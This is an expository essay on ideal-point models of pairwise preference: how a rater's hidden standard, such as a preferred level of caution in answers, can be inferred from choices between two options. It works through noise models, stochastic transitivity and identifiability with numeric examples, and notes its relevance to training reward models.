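# Learning a rater's hidden standard from pairwise choices: ideal-point models and what they can identify

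## What does it mean to judge by a hidden ideal point?

An ideal-point model describes mathematically how a person chooses between options. It gives each option a position on one or more measurable features, assumes the person likes one position best, and predicts that they will pick whichever of two options is closer to that position. Only the choices are observed. The person isn't asked for their favourite position and may be unable to state it. Psychologists devised the model around 1950 to study preference, political scientists apply a version of it to voters and candidates, and engineers use it to work out a customer's taste from a few answers. It is also relevant to training AI systems, because developers often ask people to compare two answers and then use those choices to train a reward model, which scores a system's outputs.

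One reason to ask people for choices instead of scores is that they find it hard to put a precise number on an item, especially when several factors matter at once, and much easier to judge between two items, as Massimino and Davenport (2018) point out in *As you like it*. But each judgement carries very little information, so an observer needs a theory of how people make these judgements before inferring anything from them.

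Suppose a rater reads answers to a medical question, and each answer has a place on a caution scale from 0 (no warnings) to 10 (little except warnings). The rater's ideal is 6. Given answers at 4 and 7, the rater picks the one at 7, because it is one step from 6 and the other is two steps away. An observer who sees only this choice can't tell whether the rater's ideal is 6 or 9, or whether the rater always prefers more caution.

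### The nearest-option rule

Write a and b for the positions of the two options and w for the ideal point. The rater chooses a over b exactly when

|w − a| < |w − b|.

Squaring both distances and subtracting gives a more useful form. The w² terms cancel, and what remains is

(w − b)² − (w − a)² = 2(a − b)(w − m), where m = (a + b)/2 is the midpoint.

With a = 7, b = 4 and w = 6, the left side is 4 − 1 = 3 and the right side is 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. Since a is larger than b, the sign depends only on whether w is above or below m. The choice of 7 over 4 therefore shows only that the ideal point is above 5.5. An ideal point of 5.6 or 9 would have led to the same choice.

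A second choice can bound w from the other side. The rater picks 5 over 8, so w lies below 6.5, and the two choices together place it between 5.5 and 6.5. Some further pairs add nothing. For example, the rater picks 8 over 1, which places w above 4.5, but the earlier choices already implied that. A pair at 5.2 and 6.4 does help, because its midpoint, 5.8, falls inside the remaining interval. The rater picks 6.4, which narrows the interval to between 5.8 and 6.5.

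The same algebra holds when answers differ in several features. Positions become vectors, and Massimino and Davenport derive the corresponding form:

‖w − b‖² − ‖w − a‖² = 2(a − b)·(w − m).

The points where this expression equals zero form a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) that passes through the midpoint of the segment joining a and b, at right angles to it. Each choice places w in one of the half-spaces on either side. Let the scale for length also run from 0 to 10, and let the rater's ideal be caution 6 and length 4. One answer has caution 7 and length 7, and the other has caution 4 and length 5. The rater chooses the second because its squared distance from the ideal is 4 + 1 = 5, against 1 + 9 = 10 for the first, even though the first is closer to the ideal on caution. From this choice an observer can conclude that 3 × caution + 2 × length is below 28.5 at the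 ideal point. This limits the combination of caution and length but doesn't determine either one. For example, an ideal caution of 8 would still be possible if the ideal length were below 2.25.

Several such half-spaces overlap in a region, called the cell, that contains every ideal point consistent with the choices so far. *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (2019) describes each comparison as a query about a hyperplane. Many of these queries are redundant, as the pair at 1 and 8 was. Massimino and Davenport illustrate this with a plane crossed by many bisecting lines, where removing all but four comparisons would leave the cell unchanged.

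### Single-peaked and rising preference

The obvious alternative to this rule is a score that moves in one direction with the feature, so that more caution is always better or always worse. To compare the two rules, take three answers at 2, 5 and 9. Their midpoints, 3.5, 5.5 and 7, divide the scale into four cells, and an ideal point in each cell gives a different ranking of the answers.

| Ideal point | Ranking, best first |
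|---|---|
| below 3.5 | 2, 5, 9 |
| between 3.5 and 5.5 | 5, 2, 9 |
| between 5.5 and 7 | 5, 9, 2 |
| above 7 | 9, 5, 2 |

The rater with ideal 6 ranks the answers in the order 5, 9, 2. No linear score can produce this order. The position 5 is a weighted average of the other two (four sevenths of 2 plus three sevenths of 9), so its linear score is the same weighted average of their scores and cannot exceed both. A nonlinear score that only rises or only falls also fails, because 5 still comes between 2 and 9. Such scores can produce only the rankings in the top and bottom rows of the table.

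Preference in the two middle rows is single-peaked, meaning that it rises to a favourite level and declines on either side. *Clyde Hamilton Coombs* (Tversky, 1992), a memoir of the psychologist who developed the model, sorts attributes by whether preference has such a peak. It is natural to assume that everyone wants more money and less pain, but most people prefer an intermediate level of temperature, risk or conservatism, and they differ over which level. Coombs explained the peak by proposing that good things satiate and bad things escalate, an idea he later formalised with George Avrunin. Caution fits this pattern. Suppose that the benefit of caution x is 12x − x²/2, which grows by smaller and smaller amounts up the scale, and that the cost in tedium and evasion is x²/2, which grows by larger and larger amounts. The net value is then 12x − x², or 36 − (x − 6)², which peaks at 6 and falls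 with squared distance from 6, as the nearest-option rule requires.

That last coincidence depends on the choice of curves, however. Other curves are steeper on one side of the peak than the other, so the rater still has a favourite level, but distance from it no longer determines every choice. Suppose a rater ranks four answers, at 1, 4, 6 and 10, in the order 4, 6, 10, 1. This ranking is single-peaked, but no ideal point produces it, because preferring 4 to 6 requires w below 5 and preferring 10 to 1 requires w above 5.5. Such a rater minds a reckless answer more than a timid one, and the plain nearest-option rule cannot represent that difference. Fitting the rule to choices therefore assumes symmetry as well as a peak.

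With one feature, the ideal-point model strongly restricts which rankings can occur. In *Ranking Patterns of the Unfolding Model and Arrangements*, Kamiya, Orlik and colleagues (2004) follow an ideal point as it slides along the line. Each time it passes a midpoint between two answers, those answers, which are neighbours in the ranking, change places. If the midpoints are all distinct, m answers have m(m − 1)/2 midpoints and so only m(m − 1)/2 + 1 possible rankings. For ten answers that is 46 rankings out of 3,628,800, so a rater's choices give the model real support if they fit one of the 46. Adding features loosens the restriction, so an analyst who keeps adding them until the model fits has not learned much about the rater. Kamiya and colleagues note that once the number of features reaches m − 1, every ranking becomes possible and the model is of no interest. For example, two features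 are enough to fit any ranking of three answers that do not lie on one line.

The two kinds of preference are also more closely related than the table suggests. If a rater's ideal is 15, beyond the end of the scale, then every pair of answers has its midpoint below the ideal, and the rater always picks the more cautious answer, just as a rater who thinks more caution is always better would. Expanding −‖w − x‖² and dropping the term that is the same for every option leaves 2w·x − ‖x‖², a linear score with a penalty for the option's squared length. If all the options lie on a sphere around the origin, the penalty is constant and cancels from every comparison. This is why Massimino and Davenport say that on a sphere the ideal-point model can duplicate the low-rank models common in recommender systems, which score an item by a weighted sum of its attributes. When the options don't lie on a sphere,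 it cannot, because too much of an attribute can be as bad as too little.

### From Thurstone to Coombs

The statistical study of such judgements goes back to 1927, when *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, by the Chicago psychologist Thurstone, proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit. His observers compared weights, shades of grey, handwriting specimens or children's drawings on an attribute that a specimen could have more or less of. Thurstone noticed that an observer's verdict on the same pair can change from one occasion to the next. He inferred that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates, and he used the proportion of verdicts in favour of one specimen to measure how far apart the two are on a psychological scale. In this theory, the observer reports which specimen has more of the attribute. Handwriting can be too ornate or too plain, but Thurstone's scale measures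 its perceived excellence, so a higher position is always better.

Clyde Coombs went to Chicago in 1937 as Thurstone's research assistant. According to Tversky, a former student of his, Coombs came to think that the probabilistic approach relied on strong assumptions that nobody could check, and he looked for a method that used only the order of people's preferences. He began work on the ideal point at Harvard in 1948–49 and published the theory from 1950 on. He called the technique unfolding. If the caution scale is a strip of paper folded at 6, so that both halves point the same way, the answers at 2, 5 and 9 appear in the order 5, 9, 2 when read outwards from the fold. That order is the rater's ranking. For another rater, the same strip is folded at a different place. Unfolding recovers the strip from the folded orders of many raters. Coombs also reused one of Thurstone's materials, shades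 of grey, in an experiment at Amsterdam in 1955–56. People chose among the shades, and to explain their choices he needed each person's idea of a perfect grey, which a scale from light to dark does not contain.

Research on voting led to a similar model. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) recount in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* that Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if the alternatives lie on one axis and every voter's preference is single-peaked, majority votes cannot form a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. The nearest-option rule on a line is the most restrictive of the conditions in their survey that guarantee an alternative no other can defeat by majority. Black's condition requires only a single peak, while Coombs's rule also requires the ranking to follow distance from the ideal point, so the rater who ranks 4, 6, 10, 1 satisfies Black's condition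 but violates Coombs's rule. Spatial models of voting extended the idea to several issues by representing voters and candidates as points in the same space.

The model is still used in much the same form. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) represent a user's preference as a point w and each question as a hyperplane that bisects the line between two items. They apply this to text summaries and to the settings of a simulated robot.

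### The vocabulary of the statistical model

The hidden ideal is a latent variable, meaning a quantity that no one observes and that has to be inferred from its effects. For example, an observer sees a rater choose 7 over 4 but doesn't see the rater's ideal point, 6.

Real raters are inconsistent, so most work replaces the strict rule with a probability of choosing each option. The best-known model of this kind is the Bradley–Terry model (1952). It gives every option one score and makes the probability of choosing i over j a logistic function of the difference between their scores, 1/(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))). An answer with score 1 therefore beats an answer with score 0 about 73 per cent of the time. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) presents the model as a way to use pairwise judgements to place texts on a scale, such as the negativity of advertisements.

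The logistic curve is the link function here, the increasing function that turns a difference in scores or in closeness into a choice probability. In the running example, the answer at 7 is closer than the answer at 4 by 3 units of squared distance, and the logistic link turns 3 into a 0.95 probability of choosing the answer at 7. The Bradley–Terry model and the ideal-point model can both use this link. Bradley–Terry treats each option's score as a free parameter, while the ideal-point model computes all the scores from w and the options' positions.

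The likelihood of a candidate value is the probability that the model assigns to the observed choices when w is set to that value. For the two choices "7 over 4" and "5 over 8", the logistic link gives w = 6 a likelihood of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.91. It gives w = 8 a likelihood of about 0.0001, because a rater with ideal 8 would almost never choose the answer at 5 over the one at 8. Under the strict rule, the likelihood is 1 inside the cell and 0 outside it.

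A parameter is identifiable if the choice probabilities fix it uniquely, so that unlimited data would reveal it. Raw Bradley–Terry scores are not identifiable, because scores of 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as scores of 11 and 10. Statisticians resolve this by convention, for instance by centring the scores, as in *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), and Thurstone had already called the origin of his scale arbitrary. The ideal point w on a known caution scale avoids this problem, since the answers stay where they are when w moves. But under the strict rule, with a fixed stock of answers, every w in the same cell leads to the same choices. If the answers are at 2, 5 and 9, for example, no number of comparisons can distinguish an ideal of 6 from an ideal of 6.8.

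### A standard and a ranking

A rater's ranking covers only the answers on it, but the ideal-point rule can extend it to new ones. Massimino and Davenport remark that most research on learning from comparisons aims at a correct ranked list for a given user and offers no guarantee about the parameters behind it. Suppose a rater ranks answers at 2, 5 and 9 in the order 5, 9, 2, and two new answers are added at 6 and 8. Neither the ranking alone nor three free Bradley–Terry scores for the old answers can predict which new answer the rater will choose. Under the ideal-point rule, the ranking places w between 5.5 and 7. The midpoint of the new answers is 7, so the rater will choose the one at 6.

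A linear score in caution would also make predictions about new answers, some of them wrong. Fitted to the single choice of 7 over 4, the score rises with caution, so it ranks an answer at 10 above the one at 7. A rater with an ideal of 6 would choose the answer at 7, which is closer. Under the ideal-point rule, the same single choice shows only that the ideal is above 5.5. It could lie on either side of 8.5, the midpoint of 7 and 10, so the choice between those two answers remains open. Even if the ideal is known to lie between 5.5 and 7, the observer cannot predict some new choices, such as the one between answers at 6 and 7, because their midpoint, 6.5, falls within that range.

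The ideal point in the model also need not match any existing item, as *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* makes explicit. If the rater's standard is 6 and the only answers are at 2, 5 and 9, the best of them is 5, but a writer who knew the standard could produce an answer the rater would prefer to all three.

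## How does noise enter a choice between two options?

If a rater picks the answer at 7 over the one at 4 on Monday and does the opposite on Friday, no ideal point fits both choices under the strict nearest-option rule. A usable model has to let some part of the process vary. Bockenholt (1993), in *Analysis of 'pick any/n' data with no prior knowledge*, lists the parts that psychologists had tried varying: the positions of the options or the ideal point, the distances between them, and the rule that turns distances into a choice. These alternatives lead to different predictions about which pairs of answers a rater will find hard.

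### Error in comparing two distances

Suppose that the ideal point stays at w, but the rater gets a slightly wrong impression of how far each answer is from it. DeSarbo, De Soete and Eliashberg (1987), in *A New Stochastic Multidimensional Unfolding Model for the Investigation of Paired Comparison*, modelled consumers in this way. Each product has a disutility equal to its squared distance from the consumer's ideal plus a random error, and the consumer takes the product with the lower disutility. A rater who works like this chooses a over b when

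|a − w|² + eₐ < |b − w|² + e_b,

or equivalently when eₐ − e_b is less than |b − w|² − |a − w|². If the two errors are independent and normal with standard deviation s, their difference is normal with standard deviation s√2. The probability of choosing a is then Φ((|b − w|² − |a − w|²)/(s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Writing k for 1/(s√2) and F for the link function gives the general form:

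P(a over b) = F(k(|b − w|² − |a − w|²)).

*Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* uses the same formula with a logistic link, and so assumes a logistic error instead of a normal one. The noise constant k measures the rater's reliability. At k = 0 the rater picks either option with equal probability, and as k grows without limit, the rater's choices approach the strict rule.

The algebra of the strict rule still applies inside the link function. Since the difference in squared distances equals 2(a − b)(w − m), the formula on one dimension becomes

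P(a over b) = F(2k(a − b)(w − m)).

Expanding the argument gives 2k(a − b)w − k(a² − b²). If k and the positions are known, this is a known number times w, minus another known number, so the unknown ideal w enters linearly, like a coefficient in ordinary logistic regression. With several features the argument is 2k(a − b)·(w − m), which is linear in every coordinate of w. This makes fitting easier because, with a logistic or normal link and a known k, the likelihood has no lower second peak where the fit could get stuck.

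The one-dimensional formula also shows that a choice is easier for such a rater when the midpoint is farther from the ideal and when the two answers are farther apart. With k = 0.133 and the usual ideal of 6, the rater picks the answer at 7 over the answer at 4 only 60 per cent of the time, because the squared distances differ by 3 while the error in comparing them has a standard deviation of about 14.

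### An ideal point that moves

*The wandering ideal point model* (De Soete, Carroll and DeSarbo, 1986) puts the randomness in the ideal point instead. The rater compares distances perfectly, but the ideal point they measure from shifts slightly with each comparison. For example, a rater who has just read about a missed diagnosis may want more warnings in the next answer than they wanted an hour ago.

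For each choice, the rater draws a fresh ideal W from a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ, then applies the strict rule to it. If a is above b, the rater chooses a exactly when W falls above the midpoint. The chance of that is

P(a over b) = P(W > m) = Φ((μ − m)/σ).

If the rater's ideal varies with mean μ = 6 and standard deviation σ = 2, the answer at 7 beats the answer at 4 with probability Φ(0.5/2) = Φ(0.25), which is again about 0.60. The rater picks the answer at 4 when the ideal falls below 5.5, the midpoint between the two answers.

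For several features, let W have mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the ideal varies on each feature and how far those variations go together. The rater chooses a when (a − b)·(W − m) is positive. That quantity is a weighted sum of normal variables, so it is normal too, with mean (a − b)·(μ − m) and variance (a − b)ᵀΣ(a − b). Hence

P(a over b) = Φ( (a − b)·(μ − m) / √((a − b)ᵀΣ(a − b)) ).

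If the ideal varies independently on each feature with the same spread σ, the denominator is σ‖a − b‖. The fraction is then the distance from μ to the boundary between the two answers, measured in units of σ and negative if μ lies on b's side. The earlier rater, whose ideal is caution 6 and length 4, preferred an answer with caution 4 and length 5 to one with caution 7 and length 7. Treating this ideal as the mean, μ is 0.69 from the boundary, so with σ = 2 the rater makes that choice with probability Φ(0.35), or 0.64.

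Both models start from the same quantity, (a − b) multiplied by the displacement of the ideal from the midpoint. The wandering model divides this quantity by a measure of how far apart the options are, but the model with comparison noise and a constant k does not.

### Pairs with the same midpoint

This difference suggests a test with two pairs of answers, one at 7 and 4 and the other at 10 and 1, which both have the midpoint 5.5. A rater with a wandering ideal should choose the higher answer equally often in both pairs, because only the midpoint matters. A rater with comparison noise should be more consistent on the wider pair. For an ideal of 6, the probabilities of choosing the higher answer are as follows.

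| Pair | Gap | Wandering ideal, σ = 2 | Comparison noise, logistic, k = 0.133 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 7 and 4 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 8 and 3 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 10 and 1 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

A rater can be as unsure when choosing between answers at 10 and 1 as between answers at 6 and 5. The answers at 10 and 1 differ greatly, but both are poor, and which is worse depends on whether the rater happens to want a little more caution or a little less.

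If the true rater has comparison noise, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 0.60 and 0.77 at the 5 per cent level requires about 115 independent choices on each pair. Moving the midpoint away from the ideal reduces the number of choices needed. For example, the pairs (5, 3) and (8, 0) share the midpoint 4. The wandering model gives 0.84 for both, while comparison noise gives 0.74 and 0.99, so about 30 choices on each pair are enough. A midpoint exactly at the ideal can't distinguish the models, because both give one half whatever the gap.

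Independent choices may be hard to get. In 1991, Carroll and De Soete pointed out in *Toward a New Paradigm for the Study of Multiattribute Choice Behavior* that people remember their earlier choices and like to appear consistent, so repeating the same pair yields correlated choices. An experimenter could avoid some of this correlation by writing many different answers at each position.

The test only covers comparison noise with a constant k. *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* allows k to differ from pair to pair, and one of its suggested settings makes k inversely proportional to the distance between the options. With a normal link and k = 1/(2σ|a − b|), the gap cancels and the comparison-noise formula for a above b becomes Φ((w − m)/σ), which is the wandering formula with w in place of μ. No set of pairwise choices could then separate the two accounts, even though the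 ideal is steady in one and moves in the other. Another of the paper's settings lets k decay exponentially with distance. On the caution scale, that would make the choice between 10 and 1 almost a coin toss, so the wider pair would become the harder one.

The effect of the gap between the options also depends on squaring the distances. A rater might instead compare plain distances with a constant error. From an ideal of 6, the answer at 7 is 1 unit nearer than the one at 4, and the answer at 10 is also 1 unit nearer than the one at 1. Whenever the ideal lies between the two options, the difference in plain distance is 2(w − m), so the gap again has no effect. Equal probabilities for the two pairs are therefore evidence against constant comparison noise on squared distances, but they are weaker evidence for a wandering ideal, because other rules predict them too.

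### Misread answers and lapses

The rater may also misjudge the answers, for example by missing a warning in the last line and placing an answer at 5 when it belongs at 7. Zinnes and Griggs proposed a model in 1974 that allows for such errors. As DeSarbo and colleagues describe it, the positions of the options and of the ideal point all follow normal distributions with a common variance, and the rater draws a separate ideal for each option in the pair. The model therefore includes noise in both the rater's perception and the ideal. In several dimensions, the choice probability comes from the doubly noncentral F distribution, which describes the ratio of two randomly varying squared distances.

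On a single scale the result is simpler, and it takes only a few steps. Let x be the perceived offset of a from its ideal and y the perceived offset of b. The rater chooses a when x² < y², which means that (y − x)(y + x) is positive, so y − x and y + x must have the same sign. If every position has spread s, these are two independent normal variables, each with standard deviation 2s. Adding the chance that both are negative to the chance that both are positive gives

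P(a over b) = Φ(g)Φ(h) + Φ(−g)Φ(−h), with g = (a − b)/(2s) and h = (w − m)/s.

The value of g depends only on the gap between the answers, and h depends only on their midpoint. When the gap is very small, the rater can barely tell the answers apart, so Φ(g) and the whole expression are both close to one half. When the gap is very wide, Φ(g) is close to 1 and the formula reduces to Φ((w − m)/s), the same form as for a wandering ideal. With s = 2 and an ideal of 6, the four pairs in the table have probabilities of 0.52, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.60.

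So misperception also makes wider pairs easier, but only up to a ceiling, whereas constant comparison noise on squared distances lets the probability climb towards 1. Two pairs are not enough to tell these apart, and an experimenter needs a series of gaps around one midpoint. Even then a curve that levels off has more than one explanation. If a rater has a wandering ideal and also makes normal comparison errors with standard deviation r, the choice probability for a above b is

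Φ( (μ − m) / √(σ² + r²/(4(a − b)²)) ).

The comparison error increases the effective spread for close pairs but has little effect on it for distant ones, which again produces a rise and then a ceiling.

Lapses are cruder. On some fraction λ of occasions the rater is tired, presses the wrong key or doesn't read the answers, and picks at random. If P is the probability from any of the models above, the observed probability becomes

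λ/2 + (1 − λ)P.

With a lapse rate of 10 per cent, no choice can be more than 95 per cent reliable, however easy the pair. Lapses pull every probability towards one half by the same proportion, so they cannot by themselves make the probabilities depend on the gap. If the rater lapses equally often on wide and narrow pairs, lapses weaken the equal-midpoint test but do not bias it.

Ignoring lapses can still distort the estimates. Suppose a careful rater with k = 1 and an ideal of 6 once picks an answer at 10 over one at 5. The squared distances are 16 and 1, so the logistic model gives this choice a probability of about 3 in 10 million. An analyst who fits that model will have to move the ideal point or lower k a long way to fit one slip. If the model includes a 10 per cent lapse rate, the same choice has a probability of 0.05 and provides little information about the ideal.

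### How preferences combine across three options

Where the noise enters also affects what two choice probabilities imply about a third. Suppose that a rater picks a over b 70 per cent of the time and b over c 90 per cent of the time. It seems reasonable that a should usually beat c, and three conditions set different minimums for how often. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least the larger of the two figures, 90 per cent, moderate stochastic transitivity at least the smaller, 70 per cent, and weak stochastic transitivity at least 50 per cent. All three conditions apply when each of the two given probabilities is at least one half.

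Comparison noise with a constant k implies strong stochastic transitivity. Every option has a single score, −k|x − w|², and the choice probability increases with the difference between two scores. If a scores above b and b above c, the difference between a and c is the sum of the other two differences, so the probability of choosing a over c is at least as high as that of choosing a over b or b over c. The Bradley–Terry model implies strong stochastic transitivity for the same reason.

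A wandering ideal can violate it. Take answers at 10, 1 and 0, with μ = 6 and σ = 2.

| Choice | Midpoint | Wandering ideal, σ = 2 | Comparison noise, logistic, k = 0.133 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 over 1 | 5.5 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 1 over 0 | 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.81 |
| 10 over 0 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.93 |

The rater prefers 1 to 0 in 99.7 per cent of choices, because only an ideal below 0.5 reverses that preference. Strong transitivity would therefore require 10 to beat 0 at least as often, but 10 wins only 69 per cent of the time, since any ideal below 5 favours 0. Moderate transitivity still holds, because it only requires 10 to beat 0 at least as often as it beats 1, which is 60 per cent of the time.

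It always holds in this model when the ideal varies equally on all features, and the proof is short. Write u for the lead of a over b in the numerator of the choice formula, and v for the lead of b over c, both zero or more. The lead of a over c is u + v. By the triangle inequality, the distance from a to c is no greater than the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. Therefore

(u + v)/d(a, c) ≥ (u + v)/(d(a, b) + d(b, c)) ≥ the smaller of u/d(a, b) and v/d(b, c).

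The last step holds because the middle fraction is a weighted average of the two on the right. Dividing by σ and applying Φ preserves the order, which gives moderate transitivity. A general covariance matrix changes how the model measures distance, but the same argument still holds. The combined fraction need not reach the larger of the two, because c may be much farther from a than from b.

Carroll and De Soete regarded this as a point in the model's favour. Someone might be indifferent between a holiday in Hawaii and one in Acapulco, but always take Hawaii plus one dollar over Hawaii alone. Strong transitivity requires that person to choose Hawaii plus a dollar over Acapulco every time, though in reality the dollar would hardly affect that choice. Moderate transitivity requires only that Hawaii plus a dollar win at least half the time. They thought weak transitivity was too permissive,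 since it would allow a to beat c just 51 per cent of the time even if a beat b 99 per cent of the time and b beat c 99 per cent of the time.

The extra dollar decides the choice between two otherwise identical holidays because they differ in nothing else. When the alternative is Acapulco, the dollar is weighed against every other difference between the two places. Dividing by the distance between the options captures this effect. Carroll and De Soete considered more than one dimension almost indispensable for such cases, but the answers at 10, 1 and 0 show that one dimension is enough if the rater's ideal wanders.

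Their example is persuasive about holidays, but it doesn't establish that raters' ideals wander. When they fitted models to 234 students' choices of which celebrity to interview, a two-dimensional wandering ideal described the data well and a model with one fixed score per celebrity did not. But the data recorded only totals for the whole group, so fixed differences between students could explain the spread. Many other models would also pass a check for moderate transitivity. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies all models in which choice depends on a difference in utility divided by a distance between the options, a class that includes Hotelling's model of spatial competition. It proves that moderate transitivity is the class's only testable restriction on choice probabilities. Passing the check therefore doesn't favor the wandering ideal over other models in the class, though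 a violation would count against it.

DeSarbo and colleagues accepted strong transitivity in their own model to avoid needing data that are difficult to collect. The wandering model, as De Soete and colleagues had formulated it, could estimate more than one ideal point only if each consumer went through the comparisons repeatedly.

*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that under strong transitivity the best achievable error in estimating the choice probabilities among n options shrinks roughly as 1/n, while the weaker condition, moderate transitivity, allows no meaningful estimate on its own. An analyst who knows where the answers lie on the caution scale can avoid this problem, because every choice probability in the wandering model then depends on only two unknowns, μ and σ.

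## When do noisy choices determine the ideal point, if the options' positions are known?

A wandering ideal on the caution scale has only two unknowns, μ and σ, so two choice probabilities might be enough to recover both. To see when they are, suppose an observer knows every answer's position and has watched one rater long enough to know the exact probability of each choice. Any remaining uncertainty then comes from the model or from the pairs shown, and observing more choices between the same pairs won't remove it.

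### Two midpoints for a wandering ideal

When a is the higher answer, the rater chooses it with probability Φ((μ − m)/σ). The normal curve Φ always rises, so the observer can invert it. Write z for Φ⁻¹(P), the point at which the curve reaches the observed probability P. Then

σz = μ − m.

Two pairs with different midpoints, m₁ and m₂, give two such equations. Subtracting one from the other removes μ:

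σ = (m₂ − m₁)/(z₁ − z₂), and then μ = m₁ + σz₁.

Different midpoints always give different values of z, so the division is never by zero. Exactly one mean μ and one spread σ fit the two probabilities, so both are identifiable.

For example, if the rater picks the upper answer 69.1 per cent of the time when the pair's midpoint is 5 (such as 6 and 4), and 15.9 per cent of the time when it is 8 (such as 9 and 7), the corresponding values of z are 0.5 and −1. Since z falls by 1.5 as the midpoint rises by 3, σ = 3/1.5 = 2 and μ = 5 + 2 × 0.5 = 6.

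One midpoint isn't enough. The rate of 0.691 at midpoint 5 implies only that μ = 5 + 0.5σ, and many raters satisfy this.

| μ | σ | Upper answer chosen, midpoint 5 | Upper answer chosen, midpoint 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 1 | 0.691 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.691 | 0.159 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.691 | 0.401 |

Replacing the pair 6 and 4 with 9 and 1 gives the same equation, because the midpoint is still 5. A single midpoint determines μ only if the choices split evenly, in which case μ = m but σ is still unknown. Two midpoints can't test the model, because some μ and σ will fit any two rates that fall as the midpoint rises. A third midpoint provides a test. If the model is right, this rater should pick the upper answer 40.1 per cent of the time at a midpoint of 6.5.

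If the rater has comparison noise and a logistic link, identifying the ideal point w also requires choices at two different midpoints. Dividing the log-odds of choosing a over b by 2(a − b) gives k(w − m), where m is the midpoint of a and b. This is a straight line in m with slope −k that crosses zero at m = w, so two midpoints are enough to determine it.

A perfectly consistent rater is harder to locate than a hesitant one. If σ is zero, the strict rule applies, z is infinite, and the observer again gets only an interval between two midpoints. Noise helps because the rater hesitates more as the midpoint nears the ideal, and noise without this property does not narrow the interval. For example, a rater who follows the strict rule but picks at random 10 per cent of the time chooses the upper answer 95 per cent of the time at every midpoint below the ideal and 5 per cent at every midpoint above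 it, so the observer gets the same interval.

### Several features and a known logistic link

With d features, take a rater who has comparison noise and a logistic link. The expanded choice formula gives, for a over b,

log-odds = 2(a − b)·(kw) − (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²)k.

This is linear in the d coordinates of kw and in the number k. Apart from a minus sign, the known coefficients form the vector v = (2(a − b), ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²), which has d + 1 entries. The choice probabilities determine both w and k exactly when the vectors v of the compared pairs span all d + 1 dimensions.

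If the vectors span the space, the observer can pick d + 1 pairs whose vectors are linearly independent and solve the resulting d + 1 linear equations for kw and k. The solution is unique, and dividing kw by k gives w. If the vectors don't span the space, some nonzero vector (s, t) is at right angles to all of them, and replacing kw by kw + εs and k by k − εt leaves every log-odds unchanged. For small nonzero ε, the new k is still positive, so the new values describe another possible rater who makes every choice with the same probability as the first.

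For example, the earlier rater's ideal is caution 6 and length 4. Let k be 0.1, and we write each answer as (caution, length).

| Pair | v | Probability of the first answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 4) and (4, 4) | (6, 0, 33) | 0.574 | 0.3 |
| (4, 5) and (4, 1) | (0, 8, 24) | 0.690 | 0.8 |
| (9, 4) and (6, 4) | (6, 0, 45) | 0.289 | −0.9 |

Subtracting the third equation from the first gives 12k = 1.2, so k = 0.1. The first equation then gives an ideal caution of 6, and the second an ideal length of 4. The third pair is needed to distinguish a noisy rater from one whose ideal lies elsewhere. The first two pairs cover both features, but they imply only that the ideal caution is 5.5 + 0.05/k and the ideal length is 3 + 0.1/k, so a rater with an ideal of (6.5, 5) and k = 0.05 would fit them equally well.

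The proof also covers noise constants that vary from pair to pair, as long as the observer knows how they vary. Each constant multiplies its pair's v by a known positive number, which doesn't change the span of the vectors. The result also holds for a wandering ideal that varies equally on all features, for the same reason, with the inverse normal CDF in place of the log-odds.

*Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives a more general theorem, with the exact rank condition for any logistic choice model whose utility is linear in its unknown parameters. The ideal-point model has this form if ‖x‖² is included as a feature alongside x. Li and Xu point out that the comparisons need not link all the options. If each option has its own free Bradley–Terry score, the scores of two unlinked groups have no common zero, but when the same parameters apply to every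 option, comparisons within one group also provide information about the other. The three pairs in the table have no answers in common, but they still determine the ideal point.

Li and Xu also note that multiplying the utility and the noise scale by the same number doesn't change the choice probabilities, so they set the noise scale by convention. In the ideal-point model, the weight on ‖x‖² serves as the noise constant. Rescaling doesn't affect w, because w is a ratio of two weights.

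A small sample may not yield an estimate even when the rank condition holds. If some candidate ideal explains every observed choice without error, increasing k always raises the likelihood, so the likelihood has no maximum. Statisticians call this separation, and Li and Xu stress that it can occur even when the parameters are identifiable.

### Options on a sphere

If chains of comparisons link all the answers, the rank condition fails exactly when the answers all lie on one hyperplane or one sphere. When it fails, the vector (s, t) from the proof makes 2s·x + t‖x‖² equal for the two answers in every compared pair, and therefore equal for all the answers. The answers lie on a hyperplane if t = 0 and on a sphere otherwise. With two features, any three answers lie on a line or a circle, so at least four are necessary.

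The hyperplane case arises when features always change together. If every answer's length score equals its caution score, no choices among those answers can distinguish a rater with ideal (6, 4) from one with ideal (5, 5).

The sphere case causes more trouble in practice because programmers often create it deliberately. They rescale embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts, to length 1 so that only their directions matter. The squared lengths then cancel, and the log-odds reduce to 2(a − b)·(kw). The observer can learn the product kw but not k or w separately, and so can find the direction of the ideal point from the origin but not its distance.

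If answers have two features and all lie on the unit circle, a rater with ideal (0.6, 0.8) and k = 2 makes every choice with the same probabilities as a rater with ideal (3, 4) and k = 0.4, because kw = (1.2, 1.6) for both. They can disagree when an answer lies off the circle. Given answers at (0.6, 0.8) and (1.8, 2.4), the first rater favours (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly their ideal, and the second favours (1.8, 2.4), which is half as far from their ideal as the other answer.

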